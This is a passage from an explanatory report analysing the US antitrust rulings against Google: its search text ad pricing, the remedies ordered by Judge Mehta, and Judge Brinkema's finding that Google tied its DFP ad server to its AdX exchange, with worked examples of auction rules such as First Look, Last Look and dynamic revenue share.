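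The judge inferred monopoly power from both the price increases and how Google decided on them. Google set its prices without considering what its rivals charged, and the main limit on its prices seemed to be the risk of complaints and bad publicity. The appeals court had treated similar behavior as a sign of monopoly power in *Microsoft*, where the company set the price of Windows without regard to other operating systems. Rising prices alone would have been weaker evidence, because even a firm with strong competitors can charge more when demand grows, though it would normally check whether its customers could get a better deal elsewhere.

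### Why text ads but not all search ads

Google had about 88 percent of the market for general search text ads in 2020, measured by advertiser spending. To enter this market, a company needs a general search engine with many users, so the barriers that protected Google in search also protected it here. Advertisers divided their spending among search engines roughly in proportion to market share. They could not easily strengthen a rival by moving money to it, because Bing could offer only as many clicks as its users made.

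A retailer such as Amazon does not need an index of the web to sell search ads to anyone who wants to reach its shoppers. Amazon had built a large business selling these ads, and other retailers had followed. Their success undermined the claim that high barriers protected Google's position in search advertising as a whole.

Google argued that advertisers could move to these other ads if text ads became too expensive, but only some can. A shoe seller can buy an ad on Amazon, or a shopping ad on Google with a picture and a price. A law firm or a bank has no physical product to advertise in either place. Nearly any business can buy text ads, which is partly why the judge treated them as a separate product. That distinction is hardest to defend for retailers, because they have the most alternatives, but Google's experiments suggest that a price increase would not drive away enough advertisers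 to make it unprofitable.

### Google's argument about quality

Google argued that the price of a click had risen because clicks had become more valuable. Better predictions and matching help an ad reach more people who want to buy. Suppose a click costs $1 and one click in 50 leads to a sale, so each sale costs the advertiser $50. If the price of a click rises to $1.20 but one click in 40 now leads to a sale, each sale costs only $48, and the advertiser is better off.

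Google could also defend each of the three pricing knobs as an improvement to the auction. Squashing gives new advertisers a better chance against established ones. Format pricing charges advertisers for features that bring them more clicks, and randomized ranking stops one advertiser from holding the top position by a trivial margin.

Judge Mehta was not persuaded that better ads explained the price increases. Google's internal documents showed that it had changed the auction to raise prices, and he saw no evidence that it had matched the increases to improvements in the ads. In the squashing example, the price rises from $1.00 to $1.41 while the ad, the user and the chance of a sale stay the same, so better quality can't explain the difference. Quality may still explain part of the rise in prices over many years. The judge found that Google had charged more than it could have in a competitive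 market, but he did not calculate how much more, and there was no competitive market to use for comparison.

Google's price increases are strong evidence that it had monopoly power, but much weaker evidence of how it got that power. The default contracts raised ad prices only indirectly, to the extent that they kept rivals from attracting more users and, with them, more advertisers. If Google would have kept most of its users without the contracts, as it argues, much of its pricing power came from having the more popular search engine, which is legal.

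### Less information and less control

Google also changed what advertisers could see and which auctions they entered. Its search query reports list the queries that triggered an advertiser's ads, along with their cost and results. A Boston plumber who bought the keyword "Boston plumber" might learn that the ad also appeared in searches for "Boston plumber salary." The plumber could then add "salary" as a negative keyword, which keeps the ad out of auctions for queries containing that word.

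In 2020 Google reduced the information in these reports about queries that brought few clicks, citing privacy. Advertisers testified that they could see fewer of the terms that triggered their ads. Each rare query may cost very little, but together they can use up a good part of a budget. Judge Mehta called the change small but considered it typical of "a monopolist unconcerned about product changes" that took control away from advertisers.

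Google had earlier changed keyword matching, which determines the queries a keyword covers. Until 2014, advertisers could restrict an ad to queries that matched their keyword exactly or with minor grammatical differences. Google then removed that option. Wider matching can help advertisers that haven't thought of every way to phrase a query, but it also puts more bidders into each auction, which Google called "thickening" the auction. If two advertisers with equally good ads bid $3 and $1 for a click, the winner pays $1. If wider matching brings in a third advertiser that bids $2, and that may never have meant to compete for that query, the winner pays $2.

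The two changes made each other worse. Once advertisers could no longer refuse wider matching, they relied more on negative keywords to keep their ads off unsuitable queries, but less complete reports made it harder to tell which negative keywords they needed. The judge attributed both changes to the default contracts, because Google could ignore what advertisers wanted without losing their business.

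### What the court ordered for advertisers

The enforcers asked for four remedies to help advertisers. In his September 2025 remedies opinion, the judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered only one, which requires Google to disclose changes to its text ad auctions. He refused to order more detailed query reports, an exact match option or the right to export all advertising data in real time.

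The proposed query reports would have contained much more than Google removed in 2020. Google already supplied all the measures on the enforcers' list except one, but combined them for all the ads that users had clicked. The enforcers wanted figures going back 18 months for each ad separately, including ads that nobody clicked. They also asked for "any other metric" that an advertiser needed, which the judge expected to cause endless disputes.

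The judge also saw little evidence that the reports would help Google's rivals. The enforcers relied on Paul Vallez, an executive at Skai, which makes software for managing search ads. Vallez testified that better data could lead some advertisers to move money to another search engine, but not that it would noticeably change the market. The judge concluded that the benefit to competition did not justify the burden.

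The judge agreed that restoring exact matching would fit the harm he had found. But more than ten years had passed, and no advertiser testified at the remedies hearing that it still needed the option. Google argued that automated bidding, in which software sets the bid for each auction, had largely replaced exact matching. Kinshuk Jerath, the enforcers' marketing expert, replied that automated bidding sets the amount offered, while keywords determine which queries an ad should match. The judge accepted that exact matching might still be useful but wanted better evidence that restoring it would increase competition.

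The request for real-time data exports failed because the enforcers had never argued that Google broke the law by restricting such exports, and the court had not discussed them in its 2024 opinion.

These refusals leave advertisers with no remedy for two harms that the judge had attributed to the contracts. He required evidence that a remedy would promote competition, not just give advertisers a better product. That standard is hard to meet when advertisers go where the users are, because better reports from Google do not bring more people to Bing.

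The disclosure remedy addresses the hidden price increases more directly. The enforcers wanted Google to report every change to the text ad auction each month. Google objected that this would be a heavy burden and might reveal trade secrets, and the judge agreed that it could mean thousands of disclosures a year. He told the enforcers to limit the requirement to certain changes, such as those Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than a set percentage.

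The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia requires Google to report changes to its ad auctions periodically to the enforcers and to a technical committee of experts that helps supervise the judgment. For each change, Google must include its public announcement or explain why none is necessary, and the enforcers may challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate. Google does not have to report experiments, but it must disclose the changes that result from them.

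This remedy does not limit what Google may charge. If the reporting threshold is low enough, it should help advertisers tell whether a price rose because Google changed the auction or because a competitor bid more. Under a 5 percent threshold that applied to each change separately, Google could raise prices by 2 percent five times, for a total increase of 10.4 percent, without reporting any of it. A threshold for the total increase over a year would catch such a series of small increases.

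The enforcers must consult the technical committee before proposing these rules, and in June 2026 the judge was still dealing with disputes about how the committee would work. He said Google deserved more information about it but expected to resolve future disagreements "very quickly," as May reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026). The judge has also refused to give Google automatic access to everything outsiders tell the committee, because that might make them reluctant to speak openly.

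## How Google tied its ad server to its ad exchange

Google let publishers get live bids from its exchange, AdX, only if they also used its ad server, DFP. This tie was at the center of Judge Brinkema's April 2025 ruling.

### The path of one impression

Suppose a reader opens an article on a newspaper's website. In the fraction of a second before an ad appears, several companies' computers exchange messages:

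1. On many sites, code in the page first asks several exchanges outside Google's system for bids. This is called header bidding.
2. The browser sends a request to the newspaper's ad server, usually DFP, along with any header bids. DFP checks whether the newspaper has promised the space to an advertiser that bought it directly.
3. DFP asks AdX for a bid. AdX describes the impression to the buying tools connected to it, which include two of Google's own, AdWords and DV360, and competitors such as The Trade Desk.
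4. Each buying tool decides which of its advertisers wants the impression most and sends AdX a bid.
5. AdX picks its winner. DFP compares that bid with the header bids and the direct sales, and tells the browser which ad to load.

Millions of mostly smaller advertisers buy both search and display ads through AdWords, now called Google Ads. They usually pay by the click, while exchanges sell by the impression, so AdWords has to convert one into the other. If an advertiser offers $2 a click and AdWords predicts clicks on 0.5 percent of impressions, a thousand impressions are worth $10 to that advertiser. DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers and agencies, buys on many exchanges besides AdX and charges a percentage of what its customers spend.

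Each company in the chain takes its fee before passing the money on. AdWords has kept about 15 percent on average, though the figure varied between auctions, and AdX kept 20 percent of what it received. The share that a tool keeps is its take rate. The table shows what happens to $10 of an advertiser's money on three routes, assuming a 10 percent fee for DV360 and for the rival exchange:

| Route | Buying tool keeps | Exchange keeps | Publisher receives |
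|---|---|---|---|
| AdWords, then AdX | $1.50 | $1.70 | $6.80 |
| DV360, then AdX | $1.00 | $1.80 | $7.20 |
| DV360, then a rival exchange | $1.00 | $0.90 | $8.10 |

The newspaper also pays for its ad server. Google charges large publishers a small amount per thousand impressions to use DFP and charges most small publishers nothing, so it earned far more from the exchange than from the server.

On these figures, a publisher gets 12.5 percent more from the same DV360 advertiser when it sells through the rival exchange. So AdX could keep its customers only if it brought them higher bids, or bids they could not get elsewhere.

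### Two policies after the DoubleClick purchase

Google bought the ad tech company DoubleClick in 2008 for $3.1 billion. DoubleClick had the leading ad server, DFP, and a young exchange, while Google had the advertisers. Google rebuilt the exchange and relaunched it in 2009 as AdX, with real-time bidding, in which buyers bid on each impression as it comes up.

Google then adopted two policies that connected the three products. Under the first, AdWords sent its advertisers' bids for open-web display ads almost exclusively to AdX. The main exception was a small program for advertisers trying to reach people who had already visited their sites. A rival exchange could sell to DV360's customers and to everyone who used an independent buying tool, but it had little access to the millions of businesses on AdWords.

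Under the second policy, AdX sent real-time bids only to DFP. A publisher with a different ad server could still sell some impressions through AdX by placing AdX code on its pages. But its server could not compare AdX's bid for a particular impression with other bids. It had to decide in advance when to offer the space to AdX, using estimates such as the average price AdX had paid before.

An example with invented numbers shows what that costs. Suppose AdX's best bid is equally likely to be $6 or $2 per thousand impressions, and the best bid from the other exchanges is equally likely to be $5 or $1, independently of AdX's. The publisher receives the winning bid.

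| Publisher's setup | Average revenue per thousand impressions |
|---|---|
| Compares all bids in real time | $4.75 |
| Asks AdX first with a floor of $3, then the others | $4.50 |
| Sends everything to AdX because its average is higher | $4.00 |
| Does not use AdX | $3.00 |

Moving to another ad server costs this publisher at least 25 cents per thousand impressions, and leaving AdX altogether costs it $1.75. A rival that gave its ad server away would save the publisher only the small DFP fee. The rival could perhaps win the publisher with software so much better that it made up for the lost bids.

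Publishers described the same calculation at trial. Stephanie Layser, a former News Corp executive, testified that the company estimated in 2017 that leaving DFP would cost it at least $9 million in ad revenue that year. Tim Wolfe of Gannett said the newspaper publisher had no realistic alternative. James Avery, the founder of Kevel, a small ad server company, testified that publishers wanted to know whether they would keep access to Google's advertisers if they switched, which Kevel could not promise.

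### Shares, fees and the exchange that charged nothing

DFP held 91 percent of the ad server market worldwide in 2022, which leaves little room to dispute Google's market power once the market is defined. Barriers to entry were also high. Publishers rarely replace an ad server because they would have to move every campaign and setting while continuing to sell ads. OpenX, which ran both an exchange and an ad server, closed the server.

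Whether AdX had monopoly power was a closer question. It handled between 54 and 65 percent of transactions on exchanges for open-web display ads, about nine times as many as its nearest rival. The Fourth Circuit has observed that companies found to be monopolists usually had market shares of 70 percent or more. A share of 54 percent can support a finding of monopoly power, but a court will want other evidence too.

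Judge Brinkema drew that evidence mainly from AdX's price. AdX charged a 20 percent fee for more than a decade, while other exchanges' fees fell to roughly 10 percent. In an internal email, a Google manager doubted that comparing two bids was worth 20 percent. In a competitive market, an exchange that charges twice its rivals' fee should lose business unless its service is much better, but AdX remained far larger than any of them.

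One rival exchange cut its take rate to zero and gained almost no business, even though a publisher would have received $10 from it on a $10 bid and only $8 from AdX. A lower fee could not bring it AdWords advertisers, and Google's auction rules inside DFP, such as one that let AdX see rivals' prices before bidding, reduced the advantage of a cheaper exchange. This is probably the best single piece of evidence about AdX because it comes close to the experiment an economist would want. But it involved only one company, whose service may have had weaknesses that a lower fee could not offset.

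Google defended AdX's price by saying that the exchange was worth more because it offered better protection against fraud and malicious ads. It also said that the fair comparison was the total fee from advertiser to publisher, and that its total was no higher than the industry's. The second argument matters more because advertisers care what their money buys and publishers care what they receive, and neither benefits from a cheaper exchange if a higher fee for the buying tool cancels the savings. Whether a court should look at the total fee depends on whether the tools form one market or several.

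### One market or several

Google proposed defining a single market in which ad tech companies match advertisers with sellers of every kind of ad space, including social networks, mobile apps and streaming television. It put its share of that market at about a quarter. Google based this proposal on *Ohio v. American Express*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about credit cards.

American Express barred shops that accepted its cards from steering customers toward cards that charged the shops less. A trial court found that this raised the fees shops paid. The Supreme Court held that the effect on shops was only half of the analysis. A card network must sell its service to the shop and the cardholder at the same time, and higher fees for shops may pay for better rewards for cardholders. Courts must therefore treat such a "transaction platform" as one market and consider the effect on both groups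 together.

Judge Brinkema accepted that an ad exchange fits this description, because every sale on AdX involves both a publisher and an advertiser. An ad server does not fit it, because only publishers use DFP, and they use it for ads they have sold directly as well as those sold on exchanges. A publisher unhappy with its ad server cannot solve the problem by adding an exchange. The two tools have different functions, prices and competitors, and one sale may pass through the products of three firms. The judge concluded that they belonged in separate markets.

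The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, disagrees. Its *Ad Tech Decision Against Google Rests on Shaky Legal Reasoning* argues that if the exchange is a platform, the whole chain is arguably one too. It also objects to leaving out closed services such as Facebook and Amazon, along with video, native ads (ads made to look like the content around them) and apps, which took 55 percent of display ad spending in 2022.

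This objection is stronger for advertisers than for publishers. An advertiser can move its budget from newspaper sites to Instagram if prices rise, but a newspaper can't switch to Facebook's ad tools, because Facebook uses them to sell its own space and does not offer them as a replacement for DFP. Because the case was largely about what publishers paid and what they could switch to, it makes sense to define the ad server market by their options. The exclusion of apps is easier to question, since many publishers have both a website and an app and would like to manage them together. ITIF concedes that the exclusions may suit some customers, such as a publisher without an app, but says the court applied them to everyone.

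The objection is stronger for the exchange, because advertisers are on one side of it. If they could easily leave, a high fee on AdX would drive them away and publishers would lose bids. Google kept charging 20 percent, which suggests that too few advertisers left to make the fee unprofitable, though total spending on social networks and apps was growing quickly over the same period.

ITIF also cites growth in US display advertising, from $18 billion in 2008 to nearly $137 billion in 2022 (about 16 percent a year), as a sign that no monopolist was holding the industry back. Those totals include social networks and apps, which the court left out of the market, so they are weak evidence about ads on independent websites. A monopolized market can also grow, as search advertising did.

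### The claim about advertisers' tools

Judge Brinkema rejected the government's third monopoly claim, which was about AdWords, because the government had not proved that advertiser ad networks form a market of their own. The government's definition excluded tools such as DV360, which also buy open-web display ads, and the tools advertisers use to buy space on social networks. For advertisers, those are real alternatives to AdWords, since a small business wants sales for its money and may not care whether they come from ads on a news site or in a Facebook feed.

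This ruling supports part of ITIF's criticism, but it appears to create a problem for the rest of the case, which has to explain how bids from AdWords could give AdX so much power if AdWords had no proven monopoly. Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) describes a mechanism that could explain it, called a competitive bottleneck. When customers on one side of a market each use only one platform and companies on the other side use several, those companies have to deal with each platform to reach its customers.

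A local plumber or small shop has little reason to run display campaigns through several buying tools, but a newspaper wants bids from as many buyers as possible. So even if AdWords competes hard with Facebook for the plumber's account, a newspaper that wants the plumber's display budget has to go through AdWords, which publishers reached through AdX. This can happen without a monopoly over advertisers, if enough of them bid only through AdWords for publishers to miss their bids.

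The failed claim did limit how much of Google's conduct the court could rule against. Judge Brinkema treated the AdWords policy mainly as a source of AdX's strength, and found that the tie was the second policy, which linked AdX to DFP. European regulators went further against the buying tools. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, the European Commission found that Google Ads shut out rival exchanges by largely steering its advertisers' demand to AdX, and that DFP gave AdX an unfair advantage in bidding. The Commission ordered Google to end both practices.

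### The DoubleClick and Admeld purchases

The government also argued that Google had built its monopolies by buying companies that could have challenged it. Besides DoubleClick, the government cited Admeld, which Google bought in 2011 for about $400 million. Admeld made a yield manager, software that helped publishers compare offers from many exchanges and networks and sell each impression to the best one. The government said that such a tool could have reduced publishers' dependence on DFP and AdX, and that Google bought Admeld partly to remove the threat.

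Federal authorities had examined both deals and let them proceed. The Federal Trade Commission closed its review of DoubleClick in December 2007, partly because it thought publishers could switch to other ad servers if Google tried to use DFP against its competitors. Later evidence suggests that prediction was poor, although the two policies that made switching so hard came after the review.

Judge Brinkema ruled against Google for how it used the products it had bought. She found that the purchases had helped Google gain its monopoly power, but that the government had not shown them to be anticompetitive on their own. Buying a successful product is an ordinary way to enter a market, and the government had not sued under the Clayton Act, the law that deals specifically with mergers.

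Google afterward described the ruling as half a victory because of these findings and the one on advertiser tools. The finding on the purchases mattered because a ruling that Google had acquired DFP and AdX illegally would have given the government a much simpler argument for making Google sell them.

### How the court found a tie

In legal terms, AdX is the tying product, which publishers wanted, and DFP is the tied product, which they had to accept. The judge considered four questions.

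An ad server and an ad exchange count as two products if customers want them separately, even if they use them together. The Supreme Court applied that test in *Jefferson Parish* (1984), a case about a hospital whose surgery patients had to use one group of anesthesiologists. Publishers had chosen ad servers before AdX existed, companies such as Kevel sold servers without exchanges, and most publishers used several exchanges with one server. Google combined DFP and AdX in 2018 under the name Google Ad Manager, but the new name and shared interface did not change what customers would have bought separately.

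Google pointed out that publishers could use AdX without DFP, through the code that gave no real-time bids. To decide whether Google had made access to AdX depend on using DFP, the judge looked at whether that was a practical choice. Few publishers of any size relied on the code, and the example above shows why a publisher might reject it even if no contract prevented its use.

In *Jefferson Parish*, the hospital had about 30 percent of its local market, which was too little to show power over the first product. Google's first product, AdX, had at least 54 percent of its market, and it also had the AdWords advertisers.

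The tie clearly affected a substantial amount of commerce, because Google handled nine-tenths of ad serving for open-web publishers worldwide.

Under the usual rule against tying, a plaintiff who proves these elements does not also have to show that the arrangement did more harm than good. In *Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit refused to apply that rule to the combination of Windows and a web browser because it feared condemning new ways of joining software that customers might value. Instead, it required the government to prove harm and weigh it against the benefits. ITIF makes its best legal point here. It argues that real-time access to AdX is a design decision about how Google's exchange connects with other companies' ad servers, rather than a separate product, and that courts should be slow to second-guess such decisions.

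*Microsoft* does not bind a court in Virginia, but an appeals judge may find its caution persuasive. The weakness in ITIF's argument is that each product could work without the other. Other exchanges sent real-time bids to many ad servers, and each bid is little more than a price and some information about the ad. If the tie had given publishers something they could not get from two separate companies, such as a noticeably faster auction, the comparison with a software design would be closer. Judge Brinkema also found that the tie had actually harmed rival ad servers, which could not compete for publishers, and publishers, which lost the choice, so her conclusion does not depend entirely on the stricter rule.

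ITIF makes a weaker argument when it complains that she took the tying standard from "an entirely different section of the Sherman Act." The government had brought a separate tying claim under that section (Section 1), and a monopolist's tie can also violate Section 2.

### Whether Google was only refusing to help its rivals

Google's main legal defense was that it had no duty to deal with competitors. It relied on *Trinko*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and telecommunications law required it to share the network with rivals. A customer of one rival sued under the Sherman Act, alleging that Verizon had filled rivals' orders slowly to drive away their customers. The Court rejected the claim. It said that forced sharing can make companies less willing to invest, requires judges to set prices and terms as a regulator would, and may help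 competitors collude.

The Court left a narrow exception, based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. It had once made such profitable sales willingly, so giving them up suggested that it wanted to destroy the competitor. Google said that it had never given rival ad servers real-time access to AdX and so had no earlier arrangement to end.

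Judge Brinkema held that the refusal-to-deal defense did not apply because Google's policy restricted its own customers, the publishers, who could get real-time bids from AdX only if they also used Google's ad server. The Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in *Kodak* (1992), a case about photocopier parts. It said that Kodak's refusal to sell parts to independent repair companies might count as a refusal to deal, but that selling parts to copier owners on the condition that they also buy repairs from Kodak would not.

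This distinction may be weak, because nearly any refusal to connect with a rival's product also limits the rival's customers. If a phone maker sells a watch that works only with its own phones, one could say that it refuses to deal with other phone makers or that it ties the watch to the phone. If courts always treated such conduct as tying, *Trinko* would protect very little. The other elements of tying therefore have to limit its reach, particularly market power, which most companies that keep their products closed don't have. This issue may be Google's best chance on appeal, since the facts are largely agreed and the judges would be deciding how to classify them.

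The two descriptions also lead to different views of free-riding, which means benefiting from someone else's investment without paying for it. ITIF considers it common sense that Google should not have to let rival ad servers benefit from technology it has invested heavily in, and criticizes the judge for accepting none of Google's justifications. But AdX collects its 20 percent from every sale, whichever ad server the publisher uses, so a publisher that used Kevel's server and sold through AdX would have paid for AdX like anyone else. Google could also have charged to cover the cost of building and maintaining the connection. Google also said that the restriction helped keep auctions safe and reliable, but it could have addressed that concern by setting technical standards for ad servers that wanted to connect.

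ITIF's last objection, again based on *American Express*, is that even if the tie was illegal, the government had to show harm to both publishers and advertisers in the exchange market, which the judge had called "highly competitive" during the trial. The judge's comment was not a finding, and a market with many active competitors can still have one company nine times the size of the next. The take rate is also a partial answer to the objection. An exchange takes its fee from the money advertisers pay publishers, so a fee that is too high leaves publishers with less, or advertisers with fewer ads for their budgets, or both. Google did not show that it returned the extra 10 percent to advertisers the way a card network returns fees as rewards. ITIF's point is stronger for some of the individual auction rules, which could save advertisers money at the publishers' expense.

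### What Google gained from the tie

According to an old economic argument, a seller has no reason to impose a tie like this unless its own second product is better or cheaper. In the example, live AdX bids are worth $1.75 per thousand impressions to the publisher. Google could charge up to that amount for AdX and let the publisher choose any ad server. If Google insists on DFP, and the publisher values another server at 20 cents more, the publisher will pay only $1.55 for AdX. The seller loses whatever the tie costs the customer.

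Michael Whinston, the economist who later testified for the government in the search case, showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) that this argument can fail because it assumes that a tie doesn't change competition in the tied product. If rivals need a certain number of customers to cover their fixed costs, a tie can take away enough customers to drive those rivals out of the market, leaving the seller with two monopolies. Ad servers fit this condition well because they have large fixed costs and each extra impression costs little to serve.

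DFP, Google's second monopoly, remained cheap or free, and it benefited Google mainly by protecting AdX. An ad server decides which exchanges may bid, in what order and with what information, and then picks the winner. A strong independent company running an ad server would have tried to get publishers the best price from any exchange, including those that charged half of what AdX did. As long as publishers had to use DFP, Google could set the rules for bidding itself.

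The Justice Department put this tie at the center of its case for a breakup in September 2025. It blamed the whole problem on Google's common control of DFP, AdX and AdWords. It said the two "chief weapons" of Google's campaign were AdX and DFP's final auction logic, the part of the ad server that chooses the winning ad, and asked the court to remove both from Google's control. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) recounts that Judge Brinkema refused.

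## The auction rules that favoured Google's exchange

Publishers that left DFP lost live bids from AdX, so Google could decide how DFP compared AdX with other exchanges. Google changed the rules repeatedly through 2019, and most of the changes gave AdX priority over other exchanges or information they lacked. Publishers found a way around the first rule, and several of the later rules made that workaround less useful. In its own lawsuit, the rival exchange PubMatic (2025) describes the later rules as parts of a single campaign. The effect was usually a few cents per thousand impressions.

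### First Look

For years, AdX was the only exchange that could send DFP a live bid. For every other exchange, the publisher entered an estimated price, usually the average that exchange had paid in the past. DFP offered the impression to the exchange with the highest estimate, then to the next highest, until one bought it. The industry called this the waterfall.

Google put AdX ahead of the waterfall with a feature called Dynamic Allocation. DFP set AdX's floor price at the highest estimate on the list and requested a live bid from AdX. If the bid beat the floor, AdX won the impression and the other exchanges had no chance to bid on it. This advantage became known as First Look.

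Suppose the best estimate is $1.05 per thousand impressions and AdX bids $1.07. Another exchange has an advertiser that would pay $1.10 for this particular reader, but DFP has only that exchange's average price, so AdX wins at $1.07. The publisher earns 3 cents per thousand less than it could have, and the other exchange loses the sale despite having the highest offer.

The damage to rivals could build up. AdX took the impressions on which it could beat a rival's average price, so other exchanges received mostly the ones that AdX's advertisers had passed over, which sold for less. A publisher that updated its estimates would then enter a lower average for the rival, giving AdX a lower floor to beat next time.

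Google argued in its defense that Dynamic Allocation earned publishers more than the waterfall alone, and it probably did. In the earlier example of a publisher choosing between AdX and other exchanges, giving AdX a First Look with a sensible floor earned more than relying on averages but less than comparing everyone's live bids. The owner of an independent ad server would have had good reason to let it accept live bids from any exchange.

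### Header bidding and Open Bidding

In the mid-2010s, publishers began to collect live bids themselves through header bidding, named after the part of the web page that holds the code. The publisher then passed the best bid to DFP as if it were an ordinary ad sale at that price. In the example, DFP would now have an actual offer of $1.10 instead of an estimate of $1.05, so AdX could no longer win with $1.07.

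Header bidding was clumsy. A publisher had to create an entry in DFP for every price it might receive, so large publishers kept hundreds of them. With entries 10 cents apart, a bid of $1.18 counted as $1.10, and AdX could beat it with $1.12. Pages also loaded a little more slowly. Publishers adopted header bidding in large numbers anyway, which suggests they thought First Look was costing them significant money. Many of them used free code from Prebid, which the Department of Justice calls "an open-source industry standard for real-time bidding."

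AdX did not take part in header bidding, so AdX and DFP remained tied, and a publisher still needed DFP to get live bids from the advertisers on AdWords. But header bidding let other exchanges compete for each impression on price, which threatened AdX's 20 percent fee.

Google answered with a service now called Open Bidding. Other exchanges could send their live bids to Google's servers, which compared them with AdX's. Publishers did not have to maintain any code, which helped small publishers with no engineers. Pages also loaded faster because the bidding took place between servers instead of in the reader's browser.

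Google charged about 5 percent on each sale that another exchange made through Open Bidding. If an advertiser pays $1.00 and the other exchange keeps 10 percent, the publisher gets 90 cents through header bidding, 85.5 cents through Open Bidding and 80 cents through AdX. The fee therefore took away nearly half of the rival's price advantage and earned Google money on impressions that its own exchange had lost. Competing exchanges also had to submit their bids to Google, which was bidding against them.

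### Last Look

Header bidding also had a side effect that gave AdX an advantage known as Last Look. DFP still gave AdX a floor price based on the best competing offer, which was now a rival's live bid. AdX therefore had the price to beat before it bid, and no other exchange got the same information about AdX.

Suppose the best header bid is $2.00 and an AdX advertiser would pay up to $3.00. In a sealed-bid auction, the AdX advertiser might offer $2.50 to be reasonably sure of winning. With Last Look, AdX wins at $2.01, and the rival can't respond because the auction is over. The publisher gets 49 cents less than it would have from the $2.50 bid.

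Last Look also gave rivals a reason to bid less, because of what economists call the winner's curse. A bidder tends to win the items that better-informed competitors did not want. Suppose an impression is equally likely to be worth $3 or $1 to any advertiser, and only AdX's buyers can tell which. A rival that bid $1.90 and won every impression would make an average of 10 cents on each, since they are worth $2 on average. But Last Look shows AdX the $1.90 bid, so its buyers can outbid the rival for every $3 impression and leave the rest. The rival then pays $1.90 for impressions worth $1. To avoid a loss it must bid $1 or less, and AdX's buyers can then get the $3 impressions for just over that bid. Real advertisers differ in what they want and AdX's buyers were not always better informed, so the effect was milder than in this example.

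In its May 2025 remedies filing, Google (2025) calls first look and last look "auction effects," which fits its account of how they arose. Google said that DFP had always given AdX the best competing price as a floor, and that publishers had made that price more accurate by entering live bids. It denied having built a special feature for AdX to spy on header bids.

Publishers could also counter Last Look by overstating the header bids they entered. If a publisher recorded a $2.00 bid as $2.20, AdX had to pay at least $2.20 to win. But if AdX's best offer was $2.10, the publisher sold to the other exchange for $2.00 and lost 10 cents. A well-judged increase could still recover part of what publishers lost to Last Look. It helped rival exchanges less, because they still had to bid before AdX. Google removed Last Look in 2019, when AdX moved to a first-price auction.

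### A fee that changed from one impression to the next

AdX could gain even more from Last Look by varying its fee. Google had promised publishers that AdX would keep 20 percent of what advertisers paid. Under a program called sell-side dynamic revenue share, AdX kept its average fee at 20 percent but charged more or less on individual impressions.

For example, two impressions each draw bids of $1.20 from two advertisers on AdX, so the winner pays the full $1.20. The first impression has a floor of $1.00, set by a live bid from a rival exchange, and the second has a floor of $0.80. AdX can win an impression only if the publisher's share of the $1.20 is at least the floor.

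With a flat fee of 20 percent, AdX can offer the publisher 96 cents for each impression, so the first one goes to the rival for $1.00. With a varying fee, AdX charges 15 percent on the first impression and offers $1.02, then charges 25 percent on the second and offers 90 cents, which still beats the floor. AdX collects $2.40 from advertisers for the two impressions and keeps 48 cents, which is 20 percent.

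| AdX's fee | First impression | Second impression | Publisher receives | AdX keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on both | Rival wins, pays $1.00 | AdX wins, pays $0.96 | $1.96 | $0.24 |
| Lowered when necessary, never above 20% | AdX wins, pays $1.00 | AdX wins, pays $0.96 | $1.96 | $0.44 |
| 15%, then 25% | AdX wins, pays $1.02 | AdX wins, pays $0.90 | $1.92 | $0.48 |

Google doubles its income, the rival loses its only sale and the publisher is 4 cents worse off. In the middle row, AdX only lowers its fee to win the first impression, which is ordinary price competition. The rival still loses its sale, but the publisher receives as much as before. The publisher loses money only when AdX recovers the discount by charging more on an impression with weaker competition.

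Any exchange can vary its fee, but Google knew how large each discount on AdX had to be. Through Last Look, it could see that the first impression required $1.00 and the second only 80 cents. A rival without that information would have had to guess, and would sometimes have cut its fee for nothing or by too little.

While the program was running, researchers, most of them at Google, published the theory behind such fees in *Dynamic Revenue Sharing* (Balseiro, Lin and colleagues, 2017). The paper starts from the flat fee. If the publisher's floor is c and the exchange keeps a share α of each sale, the exchange must collect at least c / (1 − α) from the advertiser. With a floor of $1.00 and a fee of 20 percent, that is $1.25, which is why a bid of $1.20 failed. The flat fee therefore makes the exchange reject sales that could have benefited everyone.

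The researchers then work out the most profitable policy under two kinds of promise. If the exchange promises not to exceed its maximum fee on any impression, it should sometimes accept less than its usual share, as in the middle row of the table. If it promises only to keep its average fee within the maximum, it can also sell some impressions at a loss and recover the money on others. In simulations using bids from a large ad exchange, the first policy raised the exchange's profit by 1.2 to 1.6 percent over the flat fee, and the second raised it by 8.5 to 9.6 percent. The gain was largest where many advertisers were competing and floors were not too high, since the exchange then had more room to recover its discounts.

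Balseiro and colleagues also argue that publishers benefit. The exchange still keeps no more than 20 percent overall, so it can earn more only by collecting more from advertisers, and publishers receive at least 80 percent of the additional money. The arithmetic is right for payments from AdX, which in the example pays the publisher 96 cents under the flat fee and $1.92 under the varying one. But the argument omits the $1.00 that the publisher would have received from the rival exchange, and once that is included, the publisher's income falls.

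How much that omission matters depends on what the floor represents. Suppose the publisher set the $1.00 floor in the hope of a good price, and would otherwise have filled the space with an ad worth 50 cents. The flat fee then brings in only $1.46, compared with $1.92 under the varying fee. Before header bidding, many floors were of this kind or were rough averages. Header bidding turned them into offers from competitors, so a discount that won the impression for AdX usually took a sale from one of them. The paper also assumes that exchanges compete hard and that a publisher will leave one that takes too much, but the tie made leaving AdX expensive.

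Varying fees have continued since the program ended. *Dynamic Take Rates Are A Market-Wide Squeeze Disguised As Innovation*, an opinion column in the trade publication AdExchanger, reports that Google now promotes them as "Average Revenue Share" and that a competitor, Index Exchange, has published its own model. The column argues that once two large exchanges offer varying fees, the others have to follow or lose business. Their spread to a rival supports Google's claim that the idea has a legitimate use, but it is weaker evidence about the years when AdX could combine the idea with Last Look.

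### Project Poirot

Google's next program, Project Poirot, started in 2017. It lowered the bids that DV360 sent to rival exchanges on its customers' behalf, but not the bids it sent to AdX.

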